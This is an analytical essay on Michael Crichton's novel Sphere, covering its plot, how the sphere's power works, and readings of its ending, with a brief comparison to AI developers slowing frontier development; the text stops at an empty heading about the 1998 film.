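# Michael Crichton's Sphere (1987) and its ending as a warning about power before maturity

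## The story and how the sphere's power works

*Sphere* is a 1987 science-fiction thriller by Michael Crichton. A team of scientists on the floor of the Pacific finds an alien sphere inside a sunken spacecraft, and anyone who enters the sphere gains the power to make thoughts real. The power acts on unconscious fears as readily as on deliberate wishes, and six people die as a result. The three survivors agree to use the power one last time to make themselves forget it.

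Crichton (1942–2008) trained at Harvard Medical School but made his career in novels and films. His first success under his own name was *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), about deadly spores from space. Much of his later work is about technology that goes wrong, from the robot gunslinger of *Westworld* (1973) to the cloned dinosaurs of *Jurassic Park* (1990). The SF Encyclopedia entry *Crichton, Michael* describes him as both fascinated by an increasingly mechanised society and distrustful of it.

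### The ship, the sphere and the storm

Norman Johnson is a 53-year-old psychologist who interviews the survivors of plane crashes. Years before the story opens, he wrote a government report on what sort of team should meet an alien. According to SuperSummary's study guide *Sphere*, he wrote it only for the grant money. The Navy took the report seriously and now flies him to a ship west of Tonga, where he meets the team he had proposed. Harry Adams is a mathematician and former child prodigy, Beth Halpern is a zoologist, and Ted Fielding is an astrophysicist who fears he is getting too old to become famous. Arthur Levine, a marine biologist, panics in the submarine on the way down and goes back up. Harold Barnes, a retired Navy captain, commands the expedition, and four Navy crew run the habitat, the pressurised quarters 1,000 feet below the surface.

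The team has come to examine a spacecraft half a mile long. The coral on it has been growing for at least 300 years, which seems to rule out human builders. Then a robot opens a panel beside the door and reveals buttons labeled in English. The ship is American and comes from the future. A date on a keyboard suggests that its makers built it around 2043, and it has bunks and food for a crew of twenty, though nobody seems to have used them. Harry and Ted work out that it encountered a black hole and came out in the past. In a hold full of heavy equipment, the team finds a silver sphere about 30 feet across, with a pattern on one side that looks like nothing else aboard. Their best guess is that the ship picked it up on its travels.

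Harry concludes that the team will die on the sea floor. The people who launched the ship seem to have had no idea that anyone had already found it in the Pacific. If the team got home and reported the discovery, it would be on file decades before the launch, and the builders would surely have known. Before anyone has seen the sphere, Harry asks Tina Chan, the communications officer, to help him write his will. *Beyond the Techno-thriller*, Stengler's survey of Crichton's fiction, lists the novel's technological theme as the time-loop paradox, which is the basis of Harry's prediction.

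The argument has a gap. The builders' ignorance implies that the knowledge gets lost, but dying is only one way to lose it. Death may not even be enough, because tapes of everything that happens in the habitat go to a small submarine every twelve hours, and the submarine rises to the surface by itself if nobody resets it. Barnes also describes the sphere to his superiors by telephone. For Harry to be right about the builders, living people must lose the knowledge too, and the survivors' later decision to forget explains at least part of that loss.

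A storm now threatens the support ships. Everyone except Ted votes to return to the surface, but Barnes lies about the vote, as Beth later discovers, and gets permission to stay a few hours longer because of the sphere. The sphere opens once, briefly, with nobody near it, while Norman happens to be watching a monitor. When the team finally gathers to leave, the screens show Harry back inside the spacecraft. He waves at the camera and makes a short speech, the sphere's door opens, and he steps in. Minutes later the storm arrives and the ships cut their lines, leaving the habitat on its own diesel power and out of contact for up to a week.

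### The squid

Harry comes out hours later, thirsty and disoriented, insisting they should not be on the ocean floor. After some sleep he is unusually cheerful and no longer remembers why he was worried.

When she arrived, Beth had remarked how little lived around the ship. Now a school of small glowing squid gathers outside the habitat, followed by a school of shrimp. Harry suggests that the animals have come because the divers and submarines have gone quiet, but Beth thinks the divers' electricity should have attracted them earlier. At dinner most of the team eats the squid. Harry has the shrimp, and explains that the giant squid in the film of *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Sea* terrified him as a child. (Summaries of the novel differ on whether it was the film or Jules Verne's book. Firebrace, in *Squid Theater*, calls the meeting of man and squid the definitive encounter in Verne's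 story, so either could have caused his fear.) Jellyfish appear the same evening. Jane Edmunds, the archivist, goes out to film them, and their slime eats through her helmet and suit and kills her.

Meanwhile, a code has begun to appear on the habitat's computer. Tina suspects a harmless electrical discharge from the switch to diesel. Ted sees a picture of the creature inside the sphere, but Norman, looking at the same screen, cannot see it. Goodreads' *Sphere Quotes* includes a passage from the novel on the Thematic Apperception Test, in which people reveal themselves through the stories they make up about ambiguous pictures. The code has a similar effect on the team. Harry treats it as a cipher, sends the first message back, gets a new one in reply, and solves it by matching the code to a standard keyboard. His solution gives the sender's name as Jerry.

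Jerry seems friendly, then moody. He uses slang, shows feelings, appears to read minds, and tells the team that he is "manifesting" the animals outside. Norman had warned everyone about what he calls the anthropomorphic problem, the habit of expecting an alien to be like a human. Jerry's human behavior should have made the team suspicious, but they focus on keeping him in a good mood.

Then something kills Rose Levy, the cook, and the perimeter alarms detect a very large animal. A giant squid attacks the habitat. Barnes takes Tina into the water to scare it off, but only she returns, injured. During a second attack, one of the crew turns on an electric pulse, which drives the squid away but starts fires, and Tina dies in an explosion. Only Norman, Harry and Beth are left alive.

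Norman decodes the first message again, and this time the name comes out as Harry instead of Jerry. The names differ only in their first two letters, so a small error in matching the code to the keys is enough to turn one into the other. Harry made that error himself while deciphering messages that part of his own mind was writing without his knowledge.

According to SuperSummary, the case against Harry that Norman presents to Beth rests on timing as well as the code. Jerry and the sea life appeared only after Harry had been in the sphere, and the giant squid came after Harry had talked about it. During the second attack, the squid left when Harry lost consciousness and came back when he woke. Some of this evidence is weak. Harry returned from the sphere around the time of the storm and the change of power supply, so Tina and Harry could offer ordinary explanations in good faith. The electric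 pulse would also explain why the squid left just as well as Harry's blackout does. The squid's return when he woke is harder to explain away, and the name in the code is harder still.

### The rules of the power

The survivors infer how the sphere's power works from what it does to them, roughly as follows.

1. A person gains the power by going inside. Ted slaps the sphere and shouts "Open Sesame" at it, and nothing happens to the sphere or to him. The manifestations begin after Harry enters.

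2. The holder may not remember having entered. Harry keeps a few impressions, of foam, swirling light and happiness, but cannot explain how he opened the door. Beth goes in too, and when Norman confronts her with it she rejects the idea.

3. The power acts on unconscious thoughts. Harry never decides to send a squid against the habitat; he is afraid of squid, and that is enough. Norman explains this with Carl Jung's idea of the shadow, the side of the personality that holds what a person would rather not own, and that comes to rule anyone who refuses to acknowledge it. He guesses that an alien civilisation left the sphere behind as a kind of land mine, to test whoever came across it. One of the lines on Goodreads puts the underlying psychology in a sentence: "left unattended, the irrational side of man had grown in power and scope."

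4. The power stops when its holder is fully unconscious. The word is awkward here, because the thoughts that do the damage are unconscious ones, but it is a waking person who has to be having them. Norman and Beth rely on this rule when they decide to sedate Harry.

5. A manifestation is only as complete as the thought behind it. The small squid have six tentacles. The shrimp behave as though they were feeding but have no stomachs, and no reproductive organs either, so that to Beth, in SuperSummary's paraphrase, they are almost like someone's interpretation of shrimp. A mathematician knows what a shrimp looks like from outside, and apparently that is the shrimp he gets.

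The last of these has the weakest evidence. According to SuperSummary, Beth later goes over her notes and tells Norman that the squid and shrimp were less anomalous than she first thought. She is taking Valium and having trouble concentrating at the time, so either judgement could be wrong. The idea still fits Jerry, who has a child's temper, a human vocabulary and very few of the traits one would expect of an alien.

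### Harry, then Norman, then Beth

The attacks continue even though Harry, the obvious culprit, is under sedation. Something Beth cannot see follows her back from the submarine. Kirkus Reviews' 1987 review, *Sphere*, identifies this as the moment that sets up the book's final series of twists.

Either Norman's theory about Harry was wrong, or somebody else has been in the sphere. Beth believes the second and accuses Norman. He has no memory of entering, but by now he knows that this proves little, and he comes close to believing her. He is also a plausible suspect. A jellyfish killed the first team member to die, and Norman has told Beth that a jellyfish once hurt his little brother. As a boy, Norman had gone off to play when he should have been minding him, and he felt guilty about it for years.

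Beth reasons the same way Norman had. The manifestations continue while Harry is unconscious, and she is sure that she is not responsible, so she concludes that Norman must be. Norman could accuse her on the same grounds. Each of them finds no memory of the sphere and no wish to hurt anyone, but would find the same whether innocent or guilty. Harry had been in the same position when he decoded his own messages. Beth is worse off because her own manifestations give her new evidence against Norman. SuperSummary traces both her conviction that he is to blame and her wish to kill him to things she made herself.

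Only outside evidence can settle the question, and Norman finds it in a recording of Beth entering the sphere, made by one of several cameras the Navy crew had trained on it. A sceptic could object that the power has already put messages on the habitat's computer and might also put a false picture on a screen, but the rest of the plot treats the recording as true. Norman had not been inside the sphere, so his doubt about himself was mistaken, though reasonable. Beth was simply wrong to be confident in herself.

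Beth does not accept it. She places explosives around the spacecraft and the habitat, shuts Norman in the laboratory and turns off its life support. He gets out, crosses to the spacecraft and enters the sphere, where he talks with some sort of presence about what human beings do with their imagination. He is the first to enter knowing what the sphere does, and for that reason SuperSummary credits him with the first real human control over the power. But he then arms Beth's explosives while trying to disarm them. He heads for the emergency submarine alone, but cannot leave the other two and turns back. According to the fan-written Michael Crichton Wiki, Harry then wakes and knocks Beth out, and the three of them reach the submarine shortly before the explosion destroys the ship, the sphere's resting place and the habitat.

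Norman, Beth and Harry come up alive, and all three still have the power. The Navy puts them in a decompression chamber for several days, where they have to agree on what to say about the deaths.

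## The ending as a warning about power before maturity

### In the decompression chamber

In the last scene, Norman, Harry and Beth are no longer under attack. They have several days alone together in a sealed chamber, and when it opens, the Navy will want to know why everyone else is dead.

Norman, Beth and Harry could tell the truth, but *A review by burritapal_1*, a reader's account on StoryGraph that copies out long stretches of the dialogue, gives two reasons not to. The truth would set off a huge Navy investigation that would probably implicate all three, and nobody would believe it anyway. Both worries are reasonable. Harry's fears killed six people, Beth tried to suffocate Norman and laid the explosives that destroyed the site, and Norman armed the explosives. Most of the evidence is now in pieces at the bottom of the Pacific.

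The three survivors could also lie. An accident in an underwater habitat during a typhoon is believable, and with days to rehearse they could probably all tell the same story. A lie would satisfy the Navy, but each of them would still go home able to kill someone by fearing the wrong thing.

So they decide to solve both problems by using the power to erase itself and their memory of it, and to remember a more ordinary disaster instead. Accounts of the novel differ on what that disaster is. The Michael Crichton Wiki describes a leak of toxic gas, SuperSummary describes an accident with the life-support system, and burritapal_1's review describes a mixture of ocean conditions and habitat failure.

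More importantly, SuperSummary and the Wiki also differ on how much the wish changes. In SuperSummary's version, the survivors forget what happened and have a story to explain the deaths. In the Wiki's version, they change reality so that the events never happened and gas really did kill the crew. If only three memories change, the Navy still has whatever Barnes told his superiors about the sphere by telephone, and any tapes that reached the surface. If the past changes, those records can disappear too, but it is odd that people who can rewrite the past leave their colleagues dead.

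According to the Wiki, the three agree that the forgetting can work only if they all do it together. They are giving up a lot. In a passage from the novel quoted on Goodreads, a character reflects that "all we consist of is memories", and that history and science are shared memories. A reader of the Spanish edition transcribed the next sentence, which is that giving up a memory, knowledge or the past is not easy.

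Then they do it, and Norman and Harry remember only the accident. Norman tells Beth he has just realised how beautiful she is.

### Whether Beth forgot

Readers can easily miss that compliment. *Michael Crichton* (Cohen, 1998), a review comparing *Sphere* with *The Andromeda Strain*, praises the surprising twist in the last few paragraphs, which Cohen admits missing the first time. The twist works because Beth, according to the Michael Crichton Wiki, had earlier used the power to make herself beautiful. If Norman is suddenly struck by her looks after the forgetting, she may still have the power. SuperSummary also takes her behavior as a sign that she did not forget.

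A reader, Mark R. Morley, offered a kinder explanation in a 2012 comment under Cohen's review. He had first assumed that Beth kept the power. On a second reading, he thought Crichton meant that she had grown from the experience, had unconsciously dropped some of her resentments, and looked lovelier as a result. The compliment alone doesn't rule this out, although it would mean that Beth grew from an experience she no longer remembers. Alternatively, she may have changed her looks while she had the power, and they stayed changed after it was gone.

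The Wiki leaves open whether Beth gives up the power, which seems right. Still, the evidence better supports the suspicion that she keeps it, because this explains why Crichton ends on her appearance after showing her use the power to change it.

### Who is not ready

The ending can be read as a warning about people gaining dangerous abilities before they have the wisdom to handle them. SuperSummary describes Norman as protecting humanity "from a power it isn't ready to have". Morley recalls the three survivors deciding that humanity could not handle the power.

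Both are paraphrases, and other accounts give reasons for the decision that are more specific to the survivors. They fear an inquiry, expect nobody to believe them, and know that they failed to control what the sphere gave them. They could have all these reasons without having an opinion about humanity.

Norman comes close to a general claim earlier, when he explains to Beth what has happened to Harry. In burritapal_1's transcription, he compares the sphere to the AIDS virus, which strikes the immune system "below the belt", at a level people are not prepared to deal with. He says people believe they can think whatever they want without consequences, and that the saying about sticks and stones supports this belief. Now thoughts become real, both good and bad, he adds, and "we simply aren't prepared to control our thoughts."

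Norman's "we" must mean people in general, since everyone learns the saying about sticks and stones. So the novel does contain something like "humanity is not ready", but Norman offers it as a diagnosis, some way before the decision to forget. His reason is also milder than the usual maturity reading. He says people cannot control their thoughts because they have never had to do it before. That is a lack of practice, so people could improve.

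### The case for the reading

The best argument for the maturity reading is that the story has no villain. Harry, Beth and Norman are intelligent adults at the top of their professions, and Norman had recommended them for this kind of mission. None of them enters the sphere meaning to hurt anyone. People still die because the three gain enormous power without coming to know themselves any better.

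Beth calls the sphere a mental enzyme, according to burritapal_1. An enzyme makes a chemical reaction possible without taking part in it, and the sphere likewise contributes no monsters of its own. The squid comes from Harry, who had feared squid since childhood. Before he entered the sphere, that fear had probably done little more than put him off some seafood.

Beth follows the same pattern. SuperSummary traces her distrust of men to a college professor who stole her work after their affair ended. The distrust shows before she enters the sphere, when Barnes scolds her for pressing buttons in the spacecraft and she assumes he is doing it because she is a woman. Afterwards, the power worsens her insecurities about men, and her own manifestations lead her to conclude that Norman is behind what is happening.

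Norman is the strongest evidence that better education would not have been enough. He is a psychologist, and he enters the sphere knowing what it does. Soon afterwards he arms the explosives he is trying to disarm. That may be ordinary clumsiness, but in SuperSummary's view even he never fully understands the power.

Three years later, Crichton gave a related argument to Ian Malcolm, the mathematician in *Jurassic Park* (1990). Malcolm argues that most kinds of power take years of discipline to acquire, and that the discipline changes the person. By the time a karate master can kill with his bare hands, he has become someone who won't. Malcolm thinks scientific power is more like inherited wealth, because a newcomer can read what other people have done, take the next step, and gain the power without earning it.

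The sphere takes this to an extreme, since Harry doesn't even have to read anyone else's work. He makes a short speech, a door opens and he walks in. Malcolm's argument also helps to explain why cleverness is no protection. Harry has plenty of discipline, but he acquired it in mathematics, which gave him little practice in handling his fear of squid. The comparison is imperfect, because Malcolm is attacking the way scientists work, and the characters in *Sphere* find the sphere in a cargo hold rather than inventing it.

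Scholarship on hubris in Crichton's fiction gives only indirect support for reading the ending as a warning. Hime's doctoral dissertation, *Technological hubris and the science fiction of Michael Crichton* (2002), examines seven novels and finds that in all of them technology brings tragedy in the hands of "greedy, imprudent, or arrogant men". Its abstract does not mention *Sphere*. Hime's description would fit Barnes, who lies about a vote so that he can stay near the sphere. It fits Harry less well, because although he is arrogant, his fear kills people. Stengler argues that a concern for human beings in a technological world runs through nearly all of Crichton's fiction, but he gives *Sphere* only one line in a table, under time travel. Both works make it more likely that Crichton would write a warning of this kind, but neither shows that he did so in *Sphere*.

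### Doubts about the reading

Three people are a small sample of humanity, and these three are not typical. Cohen finds their personalities extreme enough to be almost caricatures, with Harry as a depressed child and Beth as a feminist. They are also trapped under a thousand feet of water while their colleagues die around them. A rested group that knew the rules in advance might do better. A defender of the reading can answer that people are seldom rested when they gain new powers, and that the circumstances are usually more like those created by Barnes's decision to stay down through a storm.

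The ending's tone is another difficulty for reading it as a warning. Kirkus Reviews called it "pleasingly upbeat" in 1987. The reviewer may have missed the hint about Beth, as Cohen did. Without that hint, the ending is fairly cheerful, because sensible people recognise a danger and deal with it.

The novel also has a passage, which readers have copied onto Goodreads, in which scientists say that research can't be stopped, because if they don't build the bomb, someone else will. Then the bomb passes to new people, who say that if they don't use it, someone else will, and the scientists call them irresponsible. The passage ends with "Each person had a choice." Here the blame falls on individuals who pretend that they have no choice, whereas in the maturity reading it falls on a species that is too young. But the passage does make the forgetting look better, because the three characters have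 the most powerful thing anyone has ever found and don't use what someone else might do as an excuse to keep it.

Sewell (1997) argues in a master's thesis, *Carnisaurs and Capital*, that Crichton's novels only seem to criticise the present age and in fact reinforce an "ideology of the specialist". His abstract does not mention *Sphere* either, but a less friendly reading of the last scene would support his argument. Three specialists in a sealed room decide what the rest of the world may know, then make sure that nobody can ever ask them about it, which also spares them an inquiry in which they would be the suspects. They have just spent days being wrong about their own minds. If they are too immature to hold the power, they may also be too immature to make this decision for everyone else.

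The alternative was presumably to hand the matter to the Navy, which Barnes represented on this expedition. Their decision is easier to forgive for that reason, although the three were no better qualified to make it.

### Whether forgetting would work

The survivors give up the power because they can't control their thoughts, yet giving it up requires them to do exactly that. burritapal_1 found this part "a little hard to swallow". Holding a single agreed thought for a moment is arguably much easier than never having a bad one again, but the power also acts on unconscious wishes. Beth could sincerely agree to forget while some part of her wanted to stay beautiful, and she would then have kept the power.

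Even if the wish itself works, the plan succeeds only if very few people have the power, all of them agree, the erasure is complete, and no rival can get the same power elsewhere. The first condition is met, since the only three holders are in one room. The plan probably fails the second, which is serious because anyone who secretly keeps the power is in a stronger position than before. While all three knew about the power, they could watch each other, and Norman and Beth could sedate Harry when they thought he was the cause. After the forgetting, Norman and Harry can't check whether Beth kept the agreement, because they don't know they made one. If the hint about her is right, the plan has left the power with Beth alone, who recently tried to blow up the other two.

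Her secret would also support the maturity reading's premise, since someone who can't give up a power she has seen kill people is plainly not ready for it. It would undermine only the remedy.

Complete erasure has a drawback even when everyone is honest. Norman tells Beth that, in Jung's view, people have an obligation to become acquainted with their shadow, and that very few do. The days on the sea floor were a brutal way to do this, but they worked, at least for Norman and Harry. Harry found out what his fear could do, then forgot it. If immaturity means a lack of self-knowledge, the survivors have removed the danger but also thrown away the only progress anybody made. SuperSummary's guide contains a similar tension. It calls humanity unready, but it also finds in the novel the idea that people can greatly expand their perception if they accept what the mind can do and are open to exploring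 it, which nobody will do now that the survivors have forgotten.

Nobody else learns anything either. The Navy gets a report about a technical failure, which may lead to better life-support systems. The spacecraft still has to leave around 2043 and pick up the sphere on its travels. A warning might not have prevented that. The ship was found on the sea floor under centuries of coral, so if the time loop is consistent, somebody will launch it whatever the survivors say. But with a warning, its builders could have advised the crew on how to handle the sphere.

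The loop is also a reason to defend the forgetting. If the Navy's records of the sphere disappear as well, the forgetting explains why the builders don't know about it, and it leaves three of the team alive. The builders' ignorance also means that if Beth remembers the sphere, she has to keep quiet about it for half a century.

Perhaps the forgetting is worth doing even if it isn't permanent. Provided Beth forgets too, it keeps the power out of use for decades, and fewer people die because someone else's nightmare became real. If Norman is right that humans lack practice at controlling their thoughts, they might improve in that time, though it is hard to see why they would practise for a power they have never heard of. The mathematician John von Neumann took a similarly modest view of safety in a 1955 essay that *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes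 at length. He thought it unreasonable to expect a cure-all for dangerous technology. People could at best exercise good judgement from day to day, and he named only the qualities they would need, which were patience, flexibility and intelligence. By that standard, the forgetting is a poor general policy but could still be a sound one-off decision for the survivors in the decompression chamber.

In 2026 some AI developers are also trying to buy time. Crichton did not make this comparison with *Sphere*, and Alex Berenson, in *Dreams of future past*, uses *Jurassic Park* to bring Crichton into an argument about AI companies. But the language of the maturity reading is common in the field. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and that it is deeply unclear whether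 its systems "possess the maturity to wield it". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he rejected stopping AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, and argued for slowing down. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

A developer that delays its own work can't make its competitors forget theirs. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland (2026) estimated that Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this a slight underestimate. Research at the company continues in the meantime. Lifland expected more from another measure, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new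 model for AI research, which could delay full automation of that research by about two weeks if the company kept it up. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement.

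## Crichton's own account: what people imagine has consequences

When Crichton explained *Sphere* to the *Los Angeles Times* in 1987, he talked about aliens, daydreaming and television. He says nothing in the published interview about humanity being too immature for new powers. In *Alien Dreams and Atomic Bombs*, staff writer Abrams calls the book a "thriller about consciousness" and puts the phrase in quotation marks, which suggests it came from Crichton or his publisher.

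### An alien nobody could understand

Crichton had long wanted to write about contact with a superior intelligence. He thought the subject almost compulsory for a science-based writer, as the Annunciation was for a Renaissance painter. In *The Andromeda Strain* he had avoided the difficulty of portraying such an intelligence by making the alien a microbe, which can't hold a conversation. Other people's aliens disappointed him because their bodies and motives were too human. Some wanted to eat humans and some wanted to hug them, but they all stood upright with two arms, two legs and a head, and he called their other features "frosting on an anthropoid cake". He expected real contact to be much more mysterious.

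That June he made the same complaint to Peter Gorner of the *Chicago Tribune* and added that it is hard to invent a story with something inexplicable at its center.

Crichton's solution was to keep the alien out of sight. The characters encounter an object they can't explain and Jerry, who has all the faults Crichton complained of because he comes from a human mind. Abrams reprints part of the scene in which the team asks Jerry where he is from. Jerry says he is here. Asked where he began, he replies, "I began at awareness." The answer makes sense because he began in Harry's head, but someone wonders whether Awareness is a planet.

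In a passage quoted on Goodreads, the novel suggests that people imagine aliens as being like themselves because human beings are frail and don't like to be reminded of it. This lets them avoid thinking about the threat other life forms might pose "without ever intending to". Another passage suggests that aliens might ignore the physical world and instead develop a science of mind, with purely mental technology and no visible hardware. Apart from its 30 feet of visible hardware, the sphere fits this description fairly well.

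Crichton told Abrams that without real aliens to study, "we're turned back on" human beings, who are interesting and poorly understood. He didn't expect contact to improve them. He compared it to the European discovery of the New World, which in his view neither stopped wars nor made anyone a better person, and only gave people a new place to behave as they always had. In the novel's longer version of this argument, astronomers predict that contact will shock nations into peace, and historians reply that Europeans fought even harder after the discovery, partly over the new territory. Crichton's claim in the interview that "That discovery didn't make any difference at all" is far too sweeping as history, especially with regard to the people who already lived there. But he was talking about how Europeans behaved, and the same thought applies to the sphere, which gives Harry and Beth a new setting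 for fears they already had.

### Daydreaming and nuclear war

Crichton wanted the sphere to act on something people do that appears to have no consequences. "We think that daydreaming is free", he said, but in this story it matters.

Crichton thought that what people imagine matters outside the story too. A few years earlier, American television had shown several films about nuclear war, the best known being ABC's *The Day After* (1983). Crichton told Abrams that they had alarmed him. Picturing such a war in detail seemed to him "a kind of preparation or setting up" of something he didn't want to see. He also found it "kind of loony" that people treated 40 years without the use of nuclear weapons as evidence that someone would use them.

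It isn't clear how literally Crichton meant this. He was more open than most people with a Harvard medical degree to the idea that thoughts could act directly on the world. SuperSummary describes him as believing that paranormal powers were underappreciated and an unexplored science. In Kornbluth and Doorly's *Michael Crichton Interview*, an online interview from around the time of his novel *Airframe* (1996), he named his memoir *Travels* as his favorite of his books. When a reader asked about a bush he talks to in the memoir, Crichton said that it hadn't talked back, that he had only had "impressions" of it, and that he was "not nuts, just adventurous".

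His point about nuclear war doesn't depend on anything paranormal, though. People who vividly expect an attack may arm themselves, which frightens the other side into doing the same. Beth's attempt to kill Norman is an example. Her manifestations supply the false evidence against him, but she tries to kill him by ordinary physical means, and a sufficiently frightened person could have done that without the sphere.

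An obvious objection is that people also avoid disasters by imagining them. Crichton himself made a living imagining disasters. In the interview with Kornbluth and Doorly, he agrees that he has always been interested in complex technology that goes wrong, and admits to putting messages in his fiction. He then worries about airliners more than 20 years old, with their metal fatigue and uncertain maintenance. If picturing a nuclear war helps to bring one about, picturing a plane crash should be risky too. Crichton could answer that readers of a novel about aging planes learn where to look for cracks, while viewers of a film about burning cities mostly learn to expect them. This is a sensible distinction, but he didn't make it in 1987, when he objected to "thinking forward and seeing those outcomes" at all.

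### The conversation inside the sphere

The novel comes closest to Crichton's own account when Norman enters the sphere. He finds himself in a sea of translucent foam, where a presence talks to him in his thoughts. It speaks in riddles at first, then tells him plainly that the ability to imagine is the greatest power human beings have.

Goodreads quotes part of the speech. The presence says people think of imagining something as a useful step toward making it happen, but "imagining it is what makes it happen." It says they like to claim they have good and evil inside them, an angel and a devil, when they have only the ability to imagine. That ability is both the gift of the species and its danger, because people imagine wonderful and terrible things and "take no responsibility for the choice".

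If the presence is right, the dangerous ability is imagination, which everybody already has. Normally, Harry could picture a giant squid for decades without harming his colleagues, because to hurt them he would have to form a plan, find the means and go through with it, and he could stop at any point. The sphere removes those steps, and it doesn't have to make him any more frightened or hostile than he was before.

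The speech also fits the novel's other remarks about choice. The passage about scientists and the bomb ends with the claim that each person had a choice, and Norman remembers a teacher, Dr. Temkin, telling him, "You are never without choice."

This seems unfair to Harry, who never chose to be afraid of squid. People have some control over what they dwell on but much less over what comes to mind. The novel only hints at how someone might gain more control. Norman recalls another teacher, Dr. Stein, who called understanding "a delaying tactic" and lost patience with students who analysed their patients endlessly. Stein told them that only people who are afraid of the water want to understand swimming, and that other people jump in. Presumably people learn to control their imagination the same way, by doing it. But one lesson isn't enough, since Norman then leaves the sphere and arms the explosives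 by mistake.

It is also uncertain who is speaking. Crichton wanted an alien that nobody could understand, but this one lectures lucidly on human psychology. It says "your species", as an outsider would, but Jerry also seemed to be an outsider and turned out to be Harry. Norman is a psychologist who has spent days working out what the sphere does, and the presence tells him roughly what he might have concluded by himself. If the presence is part of Norman's mind, Crichton's alien remains unknowable and the speech is Norman's opinion rather than a wiser species' verdict. This makes little difference to the imagination reading, because Crichton said much the same thing to Abrams in his own voice.

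### Thoughts and wishes

In *Sphere*, what people imagine can become real without their asking for it. In stories about wishes, by contrast, somebody asks for something, gets it, and suffers for not having thought it through. King Midas, for example, asks that everything he touches turn to gold and then can't eat. The moral of these stories is to wish more carefully, or not to wish.

Neither would have helped Harry, because he didn't ask for a giant squid and wouldn't have wanted one. People spend a lot of time picturing things they don't want, such as a missed flight, a bad diagnosis or a child running into the road. This is usually helpful, since someone who has pictured the child in the road drives more slowly. But a device that carried out thoughts, rather than just granting wishes, would produce the accident.

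Such a device is also very hard to use safely through deliberate effort, because a person determined not to think about squid has to keep squid in mind to avoid them. Once Harry's fear has created a real squid that attacks the habitat, he has a much better reason to be afraid of squid than a story he came across as a child, and his fear gets worse.

Before he entered the sphere, Harry had also concluded that the whole team would die on the sea floor. He didn't want this to happen, but he may have carried that prediction into the sphere with his other thoughts, and it may have contributed to the deaths. This is only a possibility, because the squid is enough to explain them.

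The power can also produce harmless things. Harry's shrimp are good enough to eat, and SuperSummary counts Navy crewmen among the things he manifests. Beth's new looks are probably the nearest thing in the novel to an ordinary wish coming true. But the power doesn't favor wishes over worries, and the characters have more worries than usual because they are trapped under a thousand feet of water.

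The sphere would be perfectly safe for a species that only ever imagined what it wanted, because carrying out its thoughts would be the same as granting its wishes. Norman guesses that the sphere's makers left it as a kind of land mine, but it could equally have been an everyday household object.

### An ending that took twenty years

A less flattering explanation of the ending is that Crichton needed a way out of his plot. He began *Sphere* in 1967 as a companion to *The Andromeda Strain*. In the original story, scientists found a 300-year-old spaceship underwater with English markings on it, and he didn't know where to go from there. In *For Younger Readers*, a page of answers for students writing book reports, he calls the novel an odd example. He wrote part of it, stopped because he "didn't have a good ending", and returned to it twenty years later, finishing in about two months.

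Crichton understandably got stuck. The ship's builders had never heard of the discovery, so the scientists had to either die, which would make a bleak book, or go home and say nothing. On this view, he needed a convenient way to make them forget, and the sphere provided one.

But he could have worked amnesia into the plot much more simply, with a gas leak or a problem during decompression, without building more than half the novel around thoughts that come true. The two months are weak evidence too. That is fast even for Crichton, who says on the same page that the actual writing of a book usually took him four to fifteen months, but he also says that an idea "cooks" in his head for a very long time first.

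Reviewers disagreed about the result. Abrams reports mixed reviews, and sales of 5,000 copies a week from a first printing of 100,000. Locus, the science fiction trade magazine, summed up the book in one sentence as time travel, black holes, giant squids "and a real dumb ending", but didn't explain its objection to the ending. By contrast, an extract from the *New York Times Book Review* on the publisher's page for the novel says that the last ten pages "are exactly what they should be". Publishers choose such extracts to sell books, and this one is unsigned, but it probably comes from Robin McKinley's review of July 1987. McKinley also wrote that part of the fun is that the book keeps readers going even when they are pretty sure what will happen next.

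Kirkus Reviews liked the upbeat ending but found the book as a whole as lightweight as a balloon. It also compared the sphere to Pandora's box. That comparison suits the maturity reading better than Crichton's own account, because people who enter the sphere bring the troubles with them, whereas Pandora's were already in the box.

In his *Fresh Air* radio review, *Cracking Open Chricton's "Sphere"* (sic), Leonard (1987) praised the atmosphere of paranoia and suspense but complained of implausible plots and "back of the cereal box" characters. The archive's summary of the review doesn't mention the ending. Still, his complaint about the characters is a particular problem for reading the novel as a story about imagination. A novel about what is in people's minds needs characters with developed inner lives, and Harry's fear of squid and Beth's treacherous professor don't provide much depth.

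In The Awl's *Michael Crichton's 'Sphere'*, Nicole Cliffe likes the book a great deal but objects to its ending. She thinks that the survivors should have killed themselves and that "Anyone could tell you that." In her view, Crichton was never quite willing to go that far. He left everyone safe and innocent, which made the book really fun but perhaps less artistic than it could have been.

Her description leaves out the hint that Beth keeps the power, which makes the ending less comforting than she suggests. Her alternative would certainly have dealt with Beth, but it makes most sense if the problem is the power. If the problem is the human imagination, three deaths in a decompression chamber would leave everyone else's imagination unchanged. In that case the forgetting has some merit. The presence in the sphere complains that people don't choose to control their imaginings, and in the last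 scene three people agree to imagine an ordinary fatal accident and then try to do so.

### The power or the mind

The maturity reading and the imagination reading agree about most of the plot but differ once the chamber opens. The danger is over if it came from the power itself, provided Beth has kept her word. But if it came from the mind that used the power, Harry leaves the chamber as frightened of squid as ever, except that his fear can now do less damage.

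Crichton's nuclear example brings the two readings closer together. A missile can cross the world in about half an hour, so a frightened government can already turn thought into effect much faster than Harry could before he met the sphere. The danger may come from the imagination, but its severity depends on the equipment, so it is reasonable to ask who should be trusted with such equipment.

Crichton gave a reason not to rely too heavily on his interviews. He told his younger readers that he had no good answer when people asked why he had written a particular scene. He compared it to being asked why you put on the clothes you did this morning, when "you'd make up an answer". He may also have emphasised different things to different interviewers. The summary of his June 1987 radio interview, Fresh Air's *Anxieties Over New Technologies* (1987), describes *Sphere* as a book about an alien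 encounter and "a growing fear of computers".

Even so, his remarks to Abrams match the speech inside the sphere so closely that he very probably meant that scene the way he said he did. They are much weaker evidence about the last scene, which he doesn't discuss in the interview. He did say that for twenty years he didn't have a good ending.

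## How the 1998 film changed the ending

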